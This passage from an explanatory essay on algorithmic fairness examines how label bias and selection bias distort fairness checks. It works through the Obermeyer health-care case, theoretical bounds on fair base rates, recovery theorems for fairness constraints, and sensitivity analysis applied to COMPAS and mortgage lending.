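The best-known case outside the laboratory is a US health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, so they could check the same scores against both cost and health.

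The algorithm seemed fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly the same costs the following year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

The algorithm was clearly biased when judged by health. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost correctly had to underestimate Black patients' needs. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting the race column would not have changed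 its scores.

Demographic parity would have been misleading here too. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so by that measure the algorithm favoured them. A repair that equalised selection rates would have reduced their share above the threshold to about 12%. Obermeyer and colleagues instead simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

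On the strict FiND view, Black patients' worse health may itself result from discrimination, and a fair world would have equal rates of illness. But a hospital has to treat the illnesses patients actually have, so using equal rates as the target would deny help to people who need it.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different labels, using two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model, so someone who judged the models only by how well they found expensive patients would have preferred the more biased one.

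The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. The new label reduced the bias by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

This remedy replaced the label instead of repairing it, so it doesn't show whether reweighing or warping the cost data would have worked. Researchers could find out with the same records by training a model on repaired costs and testing it against the measures of health.

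The health measures are also biased. Doctors can record only the conditions they find, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year (4.3 against 4.9). Undiagnosed illness may therefore make the recorded health gap too small. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who had the test.

### How far the results carry over

The three comparisons of methods on the school data all use the same 856 records, so they don't independently confirm each other. A measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points on all the records, and about 3 points on a test set of a fifth of them. Comparing methods on the same pupils reduces this error, but small differences could still be due to chance. More random seeds don't help much, since they add no new pupils. Some pupils also appear twice, once for each subject, so a random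 split can put the same pupil in both the training and the test data.

The volunteers were also unlike professional decision-makers. Lenders and Calders recruited them through social media and survey exchanges, most were young women, and their answers had no consequences. They were especially poor at telling which girls had passed, predicting a passing grade for 88% of the girls who had passed and 84% of those who had failed. For boys, the figures were 77% and 54%. A mortgage lender has far more information about an applicant than the volunteers had about a student, and presumably makes fewer random mistakes.

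These figures do suggest that the volunteers set a higher threshold for boys, since they predicted fewer passes for boys whatever the true result. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook looked for this kind of bias by adapting signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The method uses cases where the truth is known to infer the threshold that human labellers apply to each group. The paper notes that research on fairness often acknowledges possible label bias but rarely measures it. An organisation that can establish the truth for some of its past decisions could use this method without a laboratory experiment.

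The exam results also reflect unequal opportunities, since some pupils had private tutors or more support at home, and teachers may have graded some pupils too generously. Lenders therefore warns against using the data to test whether a method makes up for unequal opportunities. This warning matters for warping and fairadapt, which none of the three comparisons included. If these methods changed boys' recorded study time to match that of girls, their output might be closer to a FiND world but further from the actual exam results. The school data can still be used to test whether a repair corrects prejudiced labels.

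The data could still be useful for testing appFiND, Leininger and colleagues' check for whether AUC rises on repaired data. A researcher could apply several repairs to the biased labels, including deliberately bad ones, and see whether the repairs that pass the check are the ones that recover the most exam results.

A ranking of methods from the school data may well not hold for mortgages, and Lenders warns against generalising from this dataset. For example, methods that equalise positive rates have roughly the right target for boys and girls, whose true pass rates differ by only 3.5 points, but the wrong one for the health care patients, who differ in how ill they are.

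Collecting second labels for part of the dataset in question would be more direct. In Wisconsin, experienced underwriters could review a random sample of old applications without seeing the applicant's race or the lender's decision. Hiding the decision matters because the doctors who saw the health care algorithm's scores corrected only a small part of its bias. If 67.9% of Black applicants deserved approval, reviewing about 270 of their applications would provide the 184 deserving cases that Adriaensen and colleagues recommend. A margin of 5 points would require nearly 1,100. The reviews would also show whether a repair approves the same people as the underwriters, although the underwriters would still take each applicant's debts as given.

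## What biased data can and cannot reveal about its own bias

Most people checking a repair have no second set of labels and must judge it from the biased data alone. Favier and colleagues combine an assumption about the fair world, such as equal base rates, with an assumption about the type of bias, and derive a pattern that the biased data must show if both are true. If the pattern is missing, at least one assumption is wrong, but finding the pattern does not prove them right, because other assumptions may fit the data equally well.

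These tests examine the target of a repair, not the repair itself. A repair that gives Black and White applicants the same approval rate is correct only if their rates would be equal in the fair world, and the data can sometimes provide evidence that they would not be.

### Testing equal base rates under label bias

Random label errors limit how predictable the recorded outcomes can be. The label-bias explanation of the Wisconsin gap is that lenders wrongly reject 28% of the Black applicants they should approve, regardless of the applicants' finances. If this is right, even a group of Black applicants who all deserve loans would have an approval rate of only 72%. The explanation would be wrong if the data contained many Black applicants with low debts and small loans and lenders had approved 90% of them.

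Favier and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition. For one group, let r be the recorded positive rate, h the highest recorded positive rate at any combination of features, and l the highest recorded negative rate at any combination. The group's positive rate in the fair world, p, must then lie between

1 − (1 − r)/l and r/h.

The upper limit takes three steps:

1. Let k be the share of the group's true positives that also have a positive record. Label bias in this model does not depend on features, so k is the same at every combination of features.
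2. No combination can have a recorded positive rate above k, provided that true negatives are less likely than true positives to have a positive record. So k is at least h.
3. True positives with a positive record make up a share kp of the group. So r is at least kp, and therefore at least hp, which means that p is at most r/h.

The same argument applied to negative labels gives the lower limit. If the base rates are equal, p is the same for both groups, so the two groups' ranges must overlap.

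Favier and colleagues work through two invented datasets that list each person's sex, highest degree and outcome. The table shows how many people have a positive outcome.

| | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| PhD | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
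| Total | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Possible fair rate | 5/7 | 10/37 to 15/37 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 2/3 |

In Dataset 1, every man with a PhD has a positive outcome and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Random errors would have blurred this pattern, so h and l are both 1 and the men's fair rate must equal their recorded rate, 5/7 or 71%. For women, l is 1 but h is only 2/3, so their fair rate can be anything from 10/37 (27%) to 15/37 (41%). The ranges do not overlap, so Dataset 1 cannot have come from equal base rates through label bias. (Strictly, it could if every man's label were reversed, which would give a fair rate of 2/7, but step 2 excludes this.)

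In Dataset 2, the ranges overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so any fair rate in that interval fits the data. Each rate implies a different explanation of the labels. Here are four examples.

| Fair rate for both sexes | Label errors that would explain Dataset 2 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 20 men and 10 women wrongly have a positive label |
| 44% | 10 men wrongly have a positive label |
| 56% | 10 women wrongly have a negative label |
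| 67% | 10 men and 20 women wrongly have a negative label |

In one of these stories, the right repair would raise the women's rate to 56%. In another, it would lower the men's rate to 44%, and nothing in Dataset 2 favours either story. Even if we knew the fair rate, we would not know which people should have a positive label. At a rate of 33%, for example, the 30 women who should have one could all have PhDs, or 18 could have PhDs, 6 master's degrees and 6 bachelor's degrees.

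On real data, the test rejects too easily for two reasons. First, it requires the exact positive rate at every combination of features, but a checker has only estimates. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, which makes the ranges too narrow. Second, real data tends to include a few people whose outcome is almost certain. Then h and l are close to 1, each group's range shrinks to its recorded rate, and any gap between those rates seems to refute equal base rates.

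A failed test shows only that at least one of the two assumptions, equal base rates and this kind of label bias, is false. Lenders' prejudice might mainly affect borderline applicants, for example, which could leave the strongest Black applicants with an approval rate of 95% even if the fair rates were equal. In the Portuguese school data, too, the errors depended on more than the pupil's sex.

### When the data fits a different fair world

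Dataset 1 does fit label bias under the other assumption, equal given features. Men and women with the same degree would then have the same fair rate, and Favier and colleagues prove that the women's recorded rates must be a straight-line function of the men's. They are, since the women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree. (A dataset with only two levels of education would always pass, because a straight line fits any two points.)

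Under this assumption the men's labels are again correct, and a third of the women who should have a positive label have a negative one. Fifteen women should be positive instead of ten, so the fair rates are 45/63 (71%) for men and 15/37 (41%) for women.

A repair that raised the women's rate to the men's would give positive labels to about 26 of the 37 women, so at least 11 of these labels would be wrong, compared with 5 wrong labels before the repair. Only 17 women have a master's or a PhD, so at least 9 of the positive labels would go to women with only a bachelor's degree, although no man with only a bachelor's has a positive label. Yet the repaired outcome would be independent of sex, so it would pass every test of whether the outcome column still reveals sex. The appFiND curve would probably rise too.

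Selection bias leaves a different pattern under equal given features. It multiplies a group's odds of a positive outcome by the same factor at every combination of features, so the ratio between men's and women's odds must be constant. With equal base rates, selection bias imposes no condition at all, because some pattern of missing people can always explain the gap. Treating the counts as exact probabilities gives these results:

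| Fair world | Type of bias | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Label bias | Ruled out | Fits |
| Equal base rates | Selection bias | Fits | Fits |
| Equal given features | Label bias | Fits | Ruled out |
| Equal given features | Selection bias | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Dataset 1 therefore has two explanations that call for completely different repairs. Either five women have the wrong label, or every label is correct and about 58 women with positive outcomes are missing from the file. (The second figure assumes that the men and the women with negative outcomes are all present.)

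The same problem affects Wisconsin. If base rates are equal, missing applicants could explain the approval gap whatever the fair rate is, so no analysis of the recorded approvals can show which rate a repair should aim for.

Favier and colleagues suggest a practical version of the tests for equal given features. A checker trains a model that uses the protected attribute, then compares people's scores before and after changing that attribute. A strong straight-line relationship between the scores points to label bias, and one between the odds points to selection bias. When the bias is small, the two patterns will be hard to tell apart, because a curve over a short range looks like a straight line.

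All of these corrections also keep the order of people's chances within each group, so the member with the higher recorded chance also has the higher fair chance. Favier and colleagues note that correcting the scores therefore amounts to choosing a different threshold for each group. This means the theory cannot account for discrimination that changes people's order within their group, which is also the main limitation of rank-preserving repairs.

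### Why a correct model can look unfair

Selection bias can also make an exactly correct model fail a fairness check. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have the same fair distribution. In each group, half the people have a high value of some feature and half have a low value, and the chance of a positive outcome is 0.8 for high and 0.2 for low. The data then loses half of the second group's positives at random.

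| | High value | Low value | Correct model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete group | 40 positive, 10 negative | 10 positive, 40 negative | 0.50 |
| Group with missing positives | 20 positive, 10 negative | 5 positive, 40 negative | 0.44 |

The correct model still scores everyone with a high value at 0.8 and everyone with a low value at 0.2. But most of the missing people had a high value, so those who remain have a lower average score. A checker who measured demographic parity on these records would find a gap of 6 points and blame the model. If the model approved everyone with a high value, the approval rates would be 50% and 40%, a gap of 10 points.

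Favier and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, if selection removes positives more often than negatives in one group and does the opposite or nothing in the other, the correct model has a gap between the groups on the biased data even though the fair rates are equal. The only exception is when the features don't help to predict the outcome. A developer who forces the gap to zero on such data pushes the model away from the correct one. Favier and colleagues use this to explain the overshooting that Wick and colleagues saw in simulations.

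Label bias doesn't cause this problem, because it changes no one's features and removes no one from the data. The correct model's average score for each group is therefore the same on the biased data as on the fair data. So a parity gap on raw test data is reasonable evidence against a model if wrong labels are the only problem, but poor evidence if people are missing.

Reweighing can remove the distortion because it changes the data before anyone measures the gap. Favier and colleagues show that its weights exactly reverse selection bias if the selection left the overall positive rate unchanged. In the example, the overall rate fell from 50% to 43%, so reweighing gives both groups a rate of 43%. This makes the groups equal again but leaves each group's odds of a positive outcome at three quarters of their fair value.

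### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

Some theorems show that a model trained on biased data can still be the right one. The best known is in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), which studies equal opportunity, the constraint that true positive rates must be equal across groups.

For example, suppose the data on the invented groups loses four fifths of the second group's positives instead of half. Among people with a high value, 8 positives and 10 negatives remain, and among those with a low value, 2 positives and 40 negatives. A model that only minimises errors now rejects the whole second group, because that produces 10 errors and approving those with a high value produces 12. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejected the whole group would also have to reject everyone in the complete group, raising the errors there from 20 to 50. The model with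 the fewest errors under this constraint approves people with a high value in both groups, which is correct.

The constraint helps because the correct model already satisfies it on the biased data. The model approves 80% of the positives in the complete group (40 of 50) and 80% of the positives that remain in the other group (8 of 10). The rates match because the missing positives were removed at random.

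Blum and Stangl prove that this works with unlimited data if three things are true of the fair world and the bias:

- The best possible model approves the same share of both groups.
- That model is wrong equally often in both groups, and its errors are random.
- The bias affects only the disadvantaged group and doesn't depend on features.

Two inequalities must also hold. Let g be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and e the best model's error rate. Let s and t be the shares of the group's positives and negatives that stay in the data, and m the share of the remaining positives that have a negative label. Then

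(1 − g)(1 − 2e) + g[(1 − e)s(1 − 2m) − et] > 0

(1 − g)(1 − 2e) + g[(1 − e)t − es(1 − 2m)] > 0.

If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone beats the correct model on the biased data, and if the second fails, approving everyone does. Both are easier to satisfy when the disadvantaged group is small, because most of the data is then the other group's clean data. If g is at most one quarter and e is below one third, both inequalities hold for any amount of bias. For a group as small as Wisconsin's Black applicants, e could be as high as 47% and they would still hold.

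This encouraging result for the mortgage data relies on the very strong assumption that errors are random. Under that assumption, every applicant has one of only two chances of deserving approval, such as 80% or 20%. Real applicants have chances across the whole range, and a small change in the threshold changes the decision for many of them.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax this assumption and prove that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. Error rates can vary from person to person as long as none exceeds a fixed limit below 50% and the base rates remain equal. For arbitrary data, their guarantee covers only people for whom the best model would be confident. It excludes people whose chances are near 50%, who are often the ones a lender most needs help with.

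The right remedy also depends on the bias. Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity, equalised odds and reweighting. Unlike equal opportunity, equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Reweighting increases the weight of the disadvantaged group's positives until positives make up the same share of both groups. The table shows which methods recover the correct model when the relevant inequalities hold.

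| | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Reweighting leaves every wrong label in place, but in this simple setting the model still approves people who were wrongly labelled negative. The extra weight makes positive labels outweigh negative ones among the people the model should approve. The model's yes-or-no decisions are then correct, although the data and the predicted probabilities are not. A repair can therefore be good enough for someone who needs only the decisions, but not for someone who wants to know what an individual's record should have been.

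Reweighting fails when missing records and wrong labels cancel out in a group's recorded rate of positive labels. In Blum and Stangl's example, 100 of 400 people in the disadvantaged group are truly positive. Two thirds of the 300 negatives are missing from the data, and half of the positives are labeled negative. The data then contains 200 people from this group, 50 of them with a positive label. The recorded rate is therefore 25%, the same as the group's true rate and the other group's rate. Comparing the group rates reveals no bias, and reweighting changes nothing, although half of the true positives still have the wrong label.

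Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails to recover the correct model under both types of bias. They are right about missing positives, since the correct model doesn't satisfy parity on the biased data. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which parity does recover the correct model, but their proof treats each group's approval rate as unaffected by the bias, which is untrue when people are missing. For mislabelled positives, Blum and Stangl's conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the correct model does satisfy parity when the features are unchanged.

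Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) support the more optimistic view in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. They prove that if a lender enforces demographic parity or equal true positive rates on data where some members of the disadvantaged group are wrongly labelled negative, its decisions still satisfy the same criterion on unbiased data. This does not hold for equal false positive rates or equalised odds. Errors in measuring the group's features change which criteria are reliable, so a checker has to know the type of bias before trusting any of these scores.

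Some data repairs come with a proof that they work. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones. The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as possible given the amount of bias. Jiang and Nachum defend the second assumption as a reasonable description of people who try to label accurately but have prejudices.

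For demographic parity, Jiang and Nachum's assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant factor in each group. Selection bias has the same effect on the odds, so the data cannot show which of the two occurred. In the example where half of one group's positives were missing, the bias halved that group's odds. Jiang and Nachum's method would raise those odds by a factor of about 2.9 relative to the other group's, instead of the 2 needed to undo the bias, because it would treat the shortage of people with a high value as a real feature of the group and adjust the labels to compensate.

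### Fair on the records but not for everyone

Equal opportunity loses its advantage when the missing positives are not a random sample. A lender, for example, has repayment records only for people who got a loan. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when a developer makes a model fair on such records and then applies it to all applicants.

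Suppose each of two groups has ten applicants who would repay, one at each credit score from 1 to 10. In the past, the lender required a score of at least 3 from the favoured group and at least 7 from the other. The repayment records therefore cover eight of these people in the favoured group and four in the other. A developer sets thresholds so that the model approves 75% of the reliable borrowers on record in each group, which means a score of at least 5 for the favoured group and at least 8 for the other. Among all the applicants who would repay, the model approves six of ten in the favoured group and three of ten in the other.

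Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap residual unfairness. They prove that it harms the same group as the original decisions if reliable borrowers from that group needed higher scores than those from the other group to get into the earlier lender's data. This can happen when the lender over-selected one group and under-selected the other. The result also holds when the lender was selective with both groups but more so with one, as long as the difference is large enough over the relevant range of scores.

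They also examined New York City's policy of stopping and frisking pedestrians. They trained a model on police stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop data. Using census data, they estimated that the rate in the city's population would still be 11% for white non-Hispanic people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped had the same other characteristics as everyone else. That is doubtful, since officers presumably choose whom to stop partly by how people look and behave.

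A checker can correct for selection bias if they have the features of everyone in the target population and selection depended only on recorded features. The correction weights each person in the data in proportion to how rarely the data includes people like them. A mortgage lender has the applications it rejected, so it could do this for repayment. The method cannot correct for people who never applied or for decisions that relied on something missing from the file.

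### Reporting a range instead of a verdict

A checker who cannot measure the bias can still calculate how much bias it would take to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and causal researchers have long used it for unmeasured influences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies it to tools that predict reoffending. These tools learn from arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same offence, especially for minor crimes.

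Their main setting assumes that arrests accurately record reoffending among Black defendants and that nobody is arrested without having reoffended. The only unknown is α, the share of White defendants who reoffended without being arrested. For each value of α, they calculate the best and worst results that any pattern of hidden reoffending could produce.

Calibration, one of the tests, requires people with the same risk score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS passes when reoffending is measured by arrests. With an α of 4%, some patterns of hidden reoffending would make COMPAS fail, and with an α of 7%, every pattern would. In a separate test that grouped people by score, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to reverse the result if they all had a score of 8 out of 10.

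Undetected reoffending can also make a fair tool look unfair. On data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate the risk for White offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if about 3% of White offenders had reoffended without being arrested. In the test that grouped people by score, this meant 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders, or 6.9% of all White reoffenders.

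They also tested what equal base rates would imply. With an α of 12%, White and Black defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend at the same rate. Yet for most patterns of hidden reoffending, the differences in error rates would grow. The AUC for White defendants, about 0.69 on the recorded arrests, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Assuming equal base rates therefore does very little to establish how well the model ranks people.

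The same approach works for a repair, such as the Wisconsin one that raises Black applicants' approval rate to 67.9%. If label bias is the only problem, the White applicants' labels are correct, and lenders approved no Black applicants by mistake, then the right target rate depends on the share of deserving Black applicants whom lenders rejected.

| Deserving Black applicants wrongly rejected | Their fair approval rate | Approvals after a repair to 67.9% |
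|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | About 840 too many |
| 10% | 54.0% | About 610 too many |
| 20% | 60.8% | About 310 too many |
| 28% | 67.5% | About 20 too many |
| 35% | 74.8% | About 300 too few |

The repair comes within 3 points of the fair rate only if lenders wrongly rejected between 25% and 31% of the deserving Black applicants. Reporting this range would be more useful than reporting that the repair had removed the approval gap, because readers could compare the range with what they know about lending in Wisconsin. The calculation covers only the number of approvals, so it does not show whether the repair approved the right people. A fuller analysis would also vary the number of deserving applicants who never applied.

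*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes it easier to change the assumptions by calculating the limits by computer, without deriving a new formula for each type of bias. It reproduces the limits of Fogliato and colleagues exactly, and also tests models trained under various fairness constraints on standard datasets. It warns that sensitivity analysis can be dangerously misleading when the assumptions are unrealistic. In Wisconsin, someone who considered only wrongful rejection rates of up to 10% would conclude with confidence that the repair goes too far, but only because of the 10% cap.

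Outside evidence can justify a narrower range. For example, a blind review of 270 Black applicants' files by experienced underwriters could estimate the fair approval rate to within about 6 points. If the underwriters' judgements were sound, an estimate of 68% would put the share of wrongful rejections at roughly 22% to 34%. The repair's target would then be at most about 6 points off in either direction.
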